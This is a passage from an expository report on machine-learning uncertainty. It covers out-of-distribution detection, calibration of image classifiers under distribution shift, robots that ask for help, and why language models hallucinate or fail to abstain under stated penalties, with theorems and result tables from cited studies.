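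However, no detector can work against every new source of inputs. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, a new source could produce only the ordinary images that it doesn't flag. This source has a different distribution, but the detector would never flag anything from it, which is worse than flagging 5% of images at random. Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which new sources matter.

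Such images are harmless if the right answers stay the same, because the system can already deal with them. But a path covered in clear ice can look just like a wet one, and a detector that uses only the image can't detect that braking will take twice the distance.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked when a learner that sees only ordinary data can approach the best detector in its class, whatever source the new data come from. They proved that it generally can't if new sources may overlap with the ordinary one. Ruling out overlap isn't enough when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the class of detectors has limited complexity. If there are finitely many inputs and the class is rich enough, the learner can succeed by eventually memorizing which inputs occur and flagging the rest. Restricting the set of new sources in advance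 can also make the task possible.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some guesses and flag some answers that are not guesses. A learner may have to guess whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7, even if similar smudges are common in its training data. It may also recognise a clear 7 in purple ink without having seen anything like it. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that the whole approach may be ill posed, because existing methods treat high uncertainty or unusual features as equivalent to distance from the training data.

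### What the learner has to assume

A learner's reply can depend only on its program, its data and the current input. If two possible worlds match in all of these but have different right answers, the learner gives the same reply in both, so it must either reply "don't know" or be wrong in at least one. Such a pair exists for almost any new question, so a learner that ever answers has to rule out some worlds without evidence. In the bar example, the learner assumes that no fight needs two people to start it. Selective classification assumes that the process producing the cases does not change, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs assumes that no new source looks like the old one.

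Suppose a learner has a list of hypotheses that are all possible. If those that fit the data disagree about an answer, the data don't settle it. If they agree, the data are sure to settle it only when the true hypothesis is on the list. A longer list makes agreement more trustworthy, but also rarer. If the list contains every possible hypothesis, then for any new yes-or-no question, half of those that fit the data will predict yes and half will predict no, so the learner can never answer a question it hasn't already seen.

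Data can sometimes expose a false assumption. If the observations rule out every hypothesis the learner is considering, the truth was not among them. A learner can also ask someone to check a random sample of its confident answers, which can reveal errors that none of its hypotheses predict. If one confident answer in 1,000 is wrong, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but by then the learner may already have acted on other wrong answers.

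## Experiments on image classifiers and robots under changed conditions

Theorems can establish what a learner has to assume, but experiments are needed to measure how badly its confidence scores fail when the assumption is false. Researchers train a network on one collection of images, test it on altered or different ones, and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. The results depend on how the network computes its confidence score.

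### Where the number comes from

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and from these it computes one score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's classifier gives "clear", "person" and "vehicle" scores of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The highest figure is the softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation because the network already produces it.

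Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the three probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled images the network did not train on. The highest probability stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that this method can't create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones if the network has none.

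Several other methods average many predictions. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes getting a confidence score by leaving dropout on when the network is in use, running the same picture through it many times with different parts switched off, averaging the probabilities and taking the highest. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several complete networks that started training from different random weights. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network.

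A Bayesian neural network averages over the posterior for all its weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the approximations. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight, doubling the number of quantities to learn, and makes predictions with randomly drawn weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through possible settings of the weights and aims to visit each in proportion to its posterior probability. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the posterior found by very computationally intensive sampling, so a poor result for a Bayesian network may be due to the approximation.

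Distance and density scores compare the features of a new picture with those of the training pictures, and treat the new picture as doubtful if its features lie far from theirs.

### Overconfident networks

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. They measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts n predictions into groups B₁, …, B_M by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

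$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Of the three invented methods that answered 100 questions near the start of this report, the flat and sorted methods both have an error of 0, and the inflated one has an error of 17 percentage points. The error therefore measures calibration but not discrimination.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, an old-style five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.9 points. A 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points, nearly all from overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut the larger network's error to 1.3 points. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error from 16.5 to 25.5 points because it overfitted the few thousand images available for setting those numbers.

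Guo and colleagues suggest a reason why training makes networks overconfident. The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising p from 90% to 99% on an image it already classifies correctly cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. In one of their training runs, the penalty on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks were also less well calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

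Temperature scaling takes very little computation and appeared to solve the problem, but Guo and colleagues chose T using images from the same collections as their test images.

### Calibration on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the images change after T is set. They distorted test pictures from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the 80 distortions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

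| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |

Every method got worse as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted pictures, but ensembles held up much better when the distortion was severe. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether this was only because an ensemble is bigger than a single network, and found that doubling the number of filters in one network did not give the same improvement. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

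The ranking of the methods varied by dataset. Variational inference performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet. For online ad clicks, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores under shift than the unadjusted network did.

Their hardest test used DNA sequences. The networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria, then received a mixture of sequences from those classes and from 60 classes absent from their training, for which every available answer was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right. Under the earlier payoffs (1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one), a system that answered whenever its confidence reached 90% would lose at least 2.5 per answer on average. The loss depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences in the mixture, which the threshold rule cannot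 take into account.

### Large pretrained models

Ensembles are harder to use with today's large models. Developers usually download one pretrained model and fine-tune it, or adjust it, for their own task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training or running several such models can take too much computation, and that members fine-tuned from the same model tend to be too similar for combining them to help.

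Ensembles that need less computation can have the same problem. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the tests of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using the strongest distortions. Deep ensembles again did best, and dropout improved on a single network. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, behaved much like one network. Evidence about full ensembles is mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites some studies in which they improved calibration under shift and others in which they were no better calibrated than their members.

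The direction of calibration errors has also changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older network designs with three newer ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. As distortions grew stronger, the newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated.

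When a network's confidence matches its accuracy more closely under changed conditions, two errors may be cancelling out. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time on ordinary pictures and reports an average confidence of 77%. In fog, its accuracy drops to 60% and its confidence to 62%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, but only because the network was underconfident to begin with. Its confidence fell by 15 points while its accuracy fell by 26, and the initial underconfidence offset most of the difference. If engineers had used temperature scaling to raise its confidence to 86% on ordinary pictures, it would be badly overconfident in the fog.

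Hekler and colleagues found that distortion generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design, but less in the newer ones. For the newer network EVA, temperature scaling added 1.8 points to the calibration error at the second-strongest distortion level and 3.4 at the strongest. The advantage of newer designs did not carry over to four collections of medical images. On those, convolutional networks, an older type of architecture, were better calibrated than the newer transformers, regardless of generation.

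Clouds caused a similar failure in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested large pretrained models for geospatial images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it, because the temperature had been fitted to clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence while keeping accuracy similar.

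When conditions don't change, simple methods often match elaborate ones. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compared two recent Bayesian methods for fine-tuning language models with ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling made the ordinary models about as good on every measure of uncertainty. The paper treats this as a weakness of the usual test, which can't distinguish a complex method from a simple baseline. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) had the same problem with methods that predict a quantity and an interval around it. On ordinary data from seven engineering datasets, the methods' intervals did not differ detectably in quality. Intervals from conformal methods contained the true value about as often as intended, and at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Coverage fell under mild shift and collapsed under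 severe shift, where every method that had to answer every case missed its target.

A method's results on ordinary data are therefore almost no guide to how well it will handle changed conditions. If a method that needs less computation matches a Bayesian one on ordinary data, that justifies using it only on ordinary data.

### Picking out the wrong answers

A system that can refer cases to a person may work adequately with poorly calibrated probabilities if its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones well. Softmax confidence is still the standard baseline for this task. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that distance scores designed to detect unfamiliar images usually predict errors less well than softmax confidence does.

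This is surprising because softmax confidence discards most of the information in the features. One of the networks Shin and Kim studied has 768 features for each picture, and confidence is a single number computed from them. A small change to the features in any of 767 independent directions leaves that number essentially unchanged. But much of what distance scores measure is how clearly a picture belongs to one category, which softmax confidence already captures. When a distance score was used alone, comparing each picture only with training pictures from its predicted category, rather than with all training pictures, improved the score by 5.6 points, measured as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. When Shin and Kim combined the score with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

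Their own method, CANARY, is meant to capture information that softmax confidence misses. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most. It then uses the remaining directions to measure the distance from the new picture to its 100th nearest neighbour among those training pictures in the predicted category. It combines this distance with softmax confidence, using a weight set on ordinary images. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence by the main measure in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and the three losses were negligible.

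The gains were often small. Two networks with the same architecture but different training gained 0.42 and 0.08 points. The benefit was largest for networks with poor softmax scores and for naturally unusual photographs, such as those in ImageNet-A, which are difficult for many classifiers. The method is worth having because it almost never makes things worse, but a system that uses it still relies mainly on softmax confidence for warning.

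Whether disagreement between ensemble members helps depends on what the system needs to detect. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that softmax confidence was better than the entropy measure of disagreement at identifying errors on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures. This makes sense because a blurred picture can cause an error even when all the networks agree on how uncertain it is. Disagreement was more informative for detecting pictures from a different collection. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against the common practice of treating variation between outputs as a stand-in for ignorance.

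Density scores have had some success with models that learn from pictures and text together. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) introduces a density method called REPVLM. Across three shifted datasets, REPVLM was best or nearly best on both of the paper's measures, although simpler density scores sometimes matched it. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, since the paper tests its own method.

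### A robot that asks which bowl

In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues tested KnowNo, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's next step and asks for help when the plan is uncertain. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The language model writes several possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the program keeps the options that meet a conformal threshold, set using earlier tasks with known answers. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

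With coverage set at 85%, the robot's plan is right in at least 85% of tasks on average, provided new tasks resemble the earlier ones and the person it asks for help always picks the right option when it is in the set. A robot that asked about everything could also meet this target, so its success rate means little unless we also know how often it asks for help. In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo met its success targets with 10–24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

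The 85% guarantee covers all instructions, including those where the robot asks a person for help. Suppose the robot receives 100 instructions, acts alone on 60 and asks about 40, and its prediction sets miss the right option 15 times. If all 15 misses are among the 60 cases where it acts alone, it is wrong in a quarter of those cases. Somebody deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised needs to know how often it is wrong when it acts alone, and the coverage guarantee doesn't provide that figure.

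If each step in a ten-step task had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole plan would succeed only about 60% of the time. KnowNo accounts for this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest confidence among its correct steps.

Much of the uncertainty in these tests came from ambiguous instructions, which a person can resolve by answering a question. KnowNo assumes that the language model has an accurate description of the objects in the scene and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. If the camera system misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the planner can assign high confidence to one option, keep only that option, and have the robot put metal in the microwave. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can detect an unclear request, but much weaker evidence that it can detect when it has misidentified the objects around it.

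### Robots without a list of options

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. These models don't produce a short list of options to count, so researchers look for other signs of trouble.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Thomas Zollo and Richard Zemel studied the models' own confidence. Averaging the confidence over several paraphrases of the same instruction improved calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on the task. That helps in deciding when to interrupt a long task, but is little help if the first movement is dangerous.

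Qiao Gu and colleagues instead trained a separate detector, called SAFE, on the internal features of such models during successful and failed attempts. In 2025 experiments with three models, in simulation and on real robots, SAFE could detect failures on tasks left out of its training. It uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold. A threshold set on successful attempts can limit false alarms on similar attempts, but it doesn't limit missed failures. For example, a detector could meet its false-alarm target and still miss 40 of 100 failures.

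INSIGHT, which Ulas Berk Karli and colleagues presented in 2025, predicts when a robot should ask for help. It tracks the model's uncertainty from one part of its output to the next, which worked far better than using a single score for the whole sequence. Detailed labels showing when help was needed gave the most reliable results, but cruder labels were competitive when the training and test conditions matched.

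A safety filter can act without waiting for a person. Junwon Seo and colleagues (2025) built one that uses a learned world model to predict the consequences of a robot's actions. It treats high uncertainty in its predictions as a hazard and steers the robot back towards situations where the predictions are less uncertain. In experiments with a robot arm, this helped avoid failures that an ordinary learned filter could misjudge as safe. The design resembles the monitor and fallback that engineers use, but the point at which it intervenes depends on a learned estimate of uncertainty. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome with low uncertainty, the filter will not intervene.

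These results are promising, but they come from particular laboratories and tasks. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) still lists measuring uncertainty and coping with unfamiliar conditions among the field's open problems.

### Changes that nobody thought to include

A controlled test can show that a method fails under a particular change, as temperature scaling did under heavy cloud, or that it copes with the changes included in the test. But researchers choose the shifts in a benchmark because they are easy to produce, already familiar or interesting, and nobody can draw a random sample of future conditions. If a detector works on nine of ten benchmark shifts, we therefore cannot assume it has a 90% chance of working on the next shift it meets in use.

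The experiments give reasons for caution. The best method for rotated digits was not the best for photographs, and the calibration of newer designs on web photographs did not carry over to medical scans. Test results can also influence a method's design. Shin and Kim set CANARY's adjustable numbers using only ordinary images, but their argument for comparing pictures within a category relied partly on results from ImageNet-A. They sensibly used ObjectNet as a held-out check, which makes it less likely that they fitted the method to one benchmark, but ObjectNet is also an existing collection.

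Robots add another difficulty because their actions affect what they see next. A small error in gripping a cup can tilt it, producing an image unlike those in the training data and leading to a larger error. Testing a detector on recorded attempts shows whether it would have raised an alarm. Testing whether the alarm prevents harm requires letting the robot stop or ask for help while it is holding the cup.

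## Experiments on language models and AI agents that must answer or abstain

An image classifier divides its confidence among a fixed list of answers. Researchers need other ways to measure the confidence of a language model, which has no such list because it can word the same answer in many ways and can also write "I don't know". They can also write the penalty for a wrong answer into the question and test whether this affects the model's response.

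### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. This can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna".

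In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and others at Anthropic showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true. They called the probability of the reply "True" P(True). Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it by applying softmax to the model's scores for "True" and "False", so scores of 3 and 1 give 88%. Kadavath's group found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The group also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

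A simpler method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct. Miao Xiong and others found in 2024 that these percentages are often too high.

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and others presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If six of a model's ten answers about a scientist's birthplace mean Vienna, three Graz and one Linz, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. If all ten mean Vienna, it is 0, even if each is worded differently. The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which tend to change from one answer to the next. As Terven and colleagues note, it can miss consistent errors. For example, a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in every answer.

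Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether the answer is right. A probe can detect signs of error that the answer itself doesn't show, but it requires access to the network and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Later work suggests that models are not always as well calibrated as early studies found. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Training them to prefer some answers over others raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference, so this training seems to have inflated the models' confidence without making it less informative.

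A model can also have a good confidence signal and not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models use theirs by giving them the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with the option to abstain. The analysis controlled for question difficulty, since a model might have learned to abstain on questions that look hard. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, had a causal effect on it. But the models didn't apply the thresholds they were given very well. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold for answering was only 10%.

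### Why facts seen once lead to errors

Language models often state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace it to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and to the way developers score models afterwards.

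Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The estimate Good used for new kinds of event implies that about 20% of future statements will concern people whose birthday is not in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that always gives a date will get only about 1 in 365 of these right.

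Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for any learning algorithm. Let s be the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, m the number of wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training statements. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

In the birthday example, m is 364 and the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ. The paper also describes an algorithm that comes close to this limit.

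The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model and the training text produce statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. A model that says "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it never saw makes none of these errors. But the training text would have given a date in those cases, so δ is about 20% and the bound falls to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. It shows that a model must do so if it imitates how often people state such facts, or if it always answers. (The calibration here is to the training text. A model could abandon it and still state well-calibrated percentages for its own answers.)

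The proof turns the language model into a classifier that has to separate true statements from false ones. Half of its test cases are true statements from the training distribution, and half are random falsehoods. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes any falsehood that the classifier accepts at least twice as often as the test contains it. The true statements that the classifier rejects are ones the model considers improbable. If they make up a certain share of the training text, a calibrated model must write improbable statements about equally often, and most of those are false when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. With V as the number of valid statements, this gives

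$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

So anything that makes true statements hard to recognise, not just a missing fact, also leads the model to write false ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these usually get many mentions. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. Their bound gives no information about such cases, because it falls to zero when every fact appears repeatedly.

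### What accuracy scores reward

Developers could train a pretrained model to admit ignorance, but it would then score lower on most tests. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else rewards any guess with some chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave even a little credit for expressing uncertainty.

This table compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row shows right answers minus wrong answers.

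| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The original lead of o4-mini therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

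Kalai and colleagues recommend "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A rule might give 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. After rescaling, this is the abstention rule from the start of this report with a penalty of 3.

They then asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models. Each cell gives the average score without the remedy and then with it. An abstention scores 0.

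| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

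The remedy worsened every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring (the first column) but improved every model's score with a stated rule. The third column's results are less impressive than they seem, because the prompt there forbids abstaining, so the researchers replaced the remedy with one that picks the better of two answers. In every column, the remedy uses more computation than a single answer.

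The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the remedy, all of them scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering. The scores don't cover the newer models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released by the end of April.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from using one remedy. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise these scores, which would be much harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. A model that handles stated penalties well might still misjudge how harmful a mistake would be when no penalty is stated.

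### A failure of knowledge or of control

A different explanation is that the model has a signal that it should abstain but doesn't act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for such a signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026). They compared answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need a document the researchers had removed.

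Just before a model writes its first token, it computes a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so it carried some information about which questions the models could answer. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin favoured answering.

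Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find which ones produce the margin. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, and also pushed every gate open in one run and shut in another. Components whose gates resisted the push, about 5% of the total in a typical model, matter to the decision. Those that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold left most of the unsupported answers in place.

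A small classifier that read the activations of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This is good evidence that the models fail to use information they have, at least on these questions. The experiment tested abstention on questions about removed documents, though, and doesn't show that a model can tell which obscure birthdays it never learned.

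The two explanations are also compatible. Kalai and colleagues explain why training might favour answering, and Nguyen and colleagues describe what such a preference looks like inside the network. None of these researchers trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to test whether the balance between the components changes.

### Whether stated penalties change decisions

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

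Wang and colleagues also had the models state their confidence, and calculated how they would have scored if a program had applied the right threshold to that confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. The table shows the scores of five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and rescaled for the size of the penalty. Always abstaining would score 0.

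| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied to its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.84 | −0.19 |

The program improved every model's score, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models fail to act on what they know. That is part of the problem, but even with the program, none of the ten models beat always abstaining. Their stated confidence was much too high for these questions; Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had a calibration error of 50 percentage points. A model that correctly applied a 91% threshold to such inflated confidence would still make heavily penalized mistakes.

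The four models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more when the threshold rose. They were mostly larger than those Wang and colleagues tested, the questions were easier, and the prompts offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, although Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small test with stated penalties.

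An increase in abstention doesn't show that a model is following the rule, either. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. In half the tests, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained and includes one larger model for comparison.

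| Model | Added line | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

The added line had a very large effect on the results, and the threshold had almost none. Someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that the rule was making the models careful. Other wording changes also mattered. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

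Without the added line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs. A model that declines a question when the confidence threshold for answering is 50% shouldn't answer it when the threshold is 90%, but one model made reversals like this on 40% of the questions.

Moon then gave each model the probability that its answer was right, so the model didn't have to estimate it. If that probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on its own answers by only about 3 percentage points. These models are small by current standards, and Moon doesn't claim that the leading ones behave the same way.

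A program outside the model can apply the threshold reliably. Moon adjusted P(True) using answers with known results, and the program released an answer only if the adjusted figure exceeded the threshold. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it scored clearly better than the added line, mainly because it answered more questions. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the program's score at the 75% threshold was worse than that of always abstaining. The error was in the adjusted probability rather than the threshold, as with the image classifiers whose temperature was set using clear pictures.

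### Training models to abstain

If prompts don't work, developers can change the rewards in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty. At the start, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered.

With a penalty of about 2.9, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above 75%. The untrained model was less accurate than that, so on average it would have done better to abstain. After training it answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, before it learned to abstain. With a penalty of about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%. It stopped answering within 80 steps, although a selective model could have kept answering the problems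 it found easy. The reward was correct in both runs, but the model learned to do nearly the same thing on every problem.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model was best at recognising unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy.

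Moon tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow stated thresholds, using training examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised this to over 93%, so the training had tied abstention to a particular form of prompt. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence undid its abstention too. The original training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

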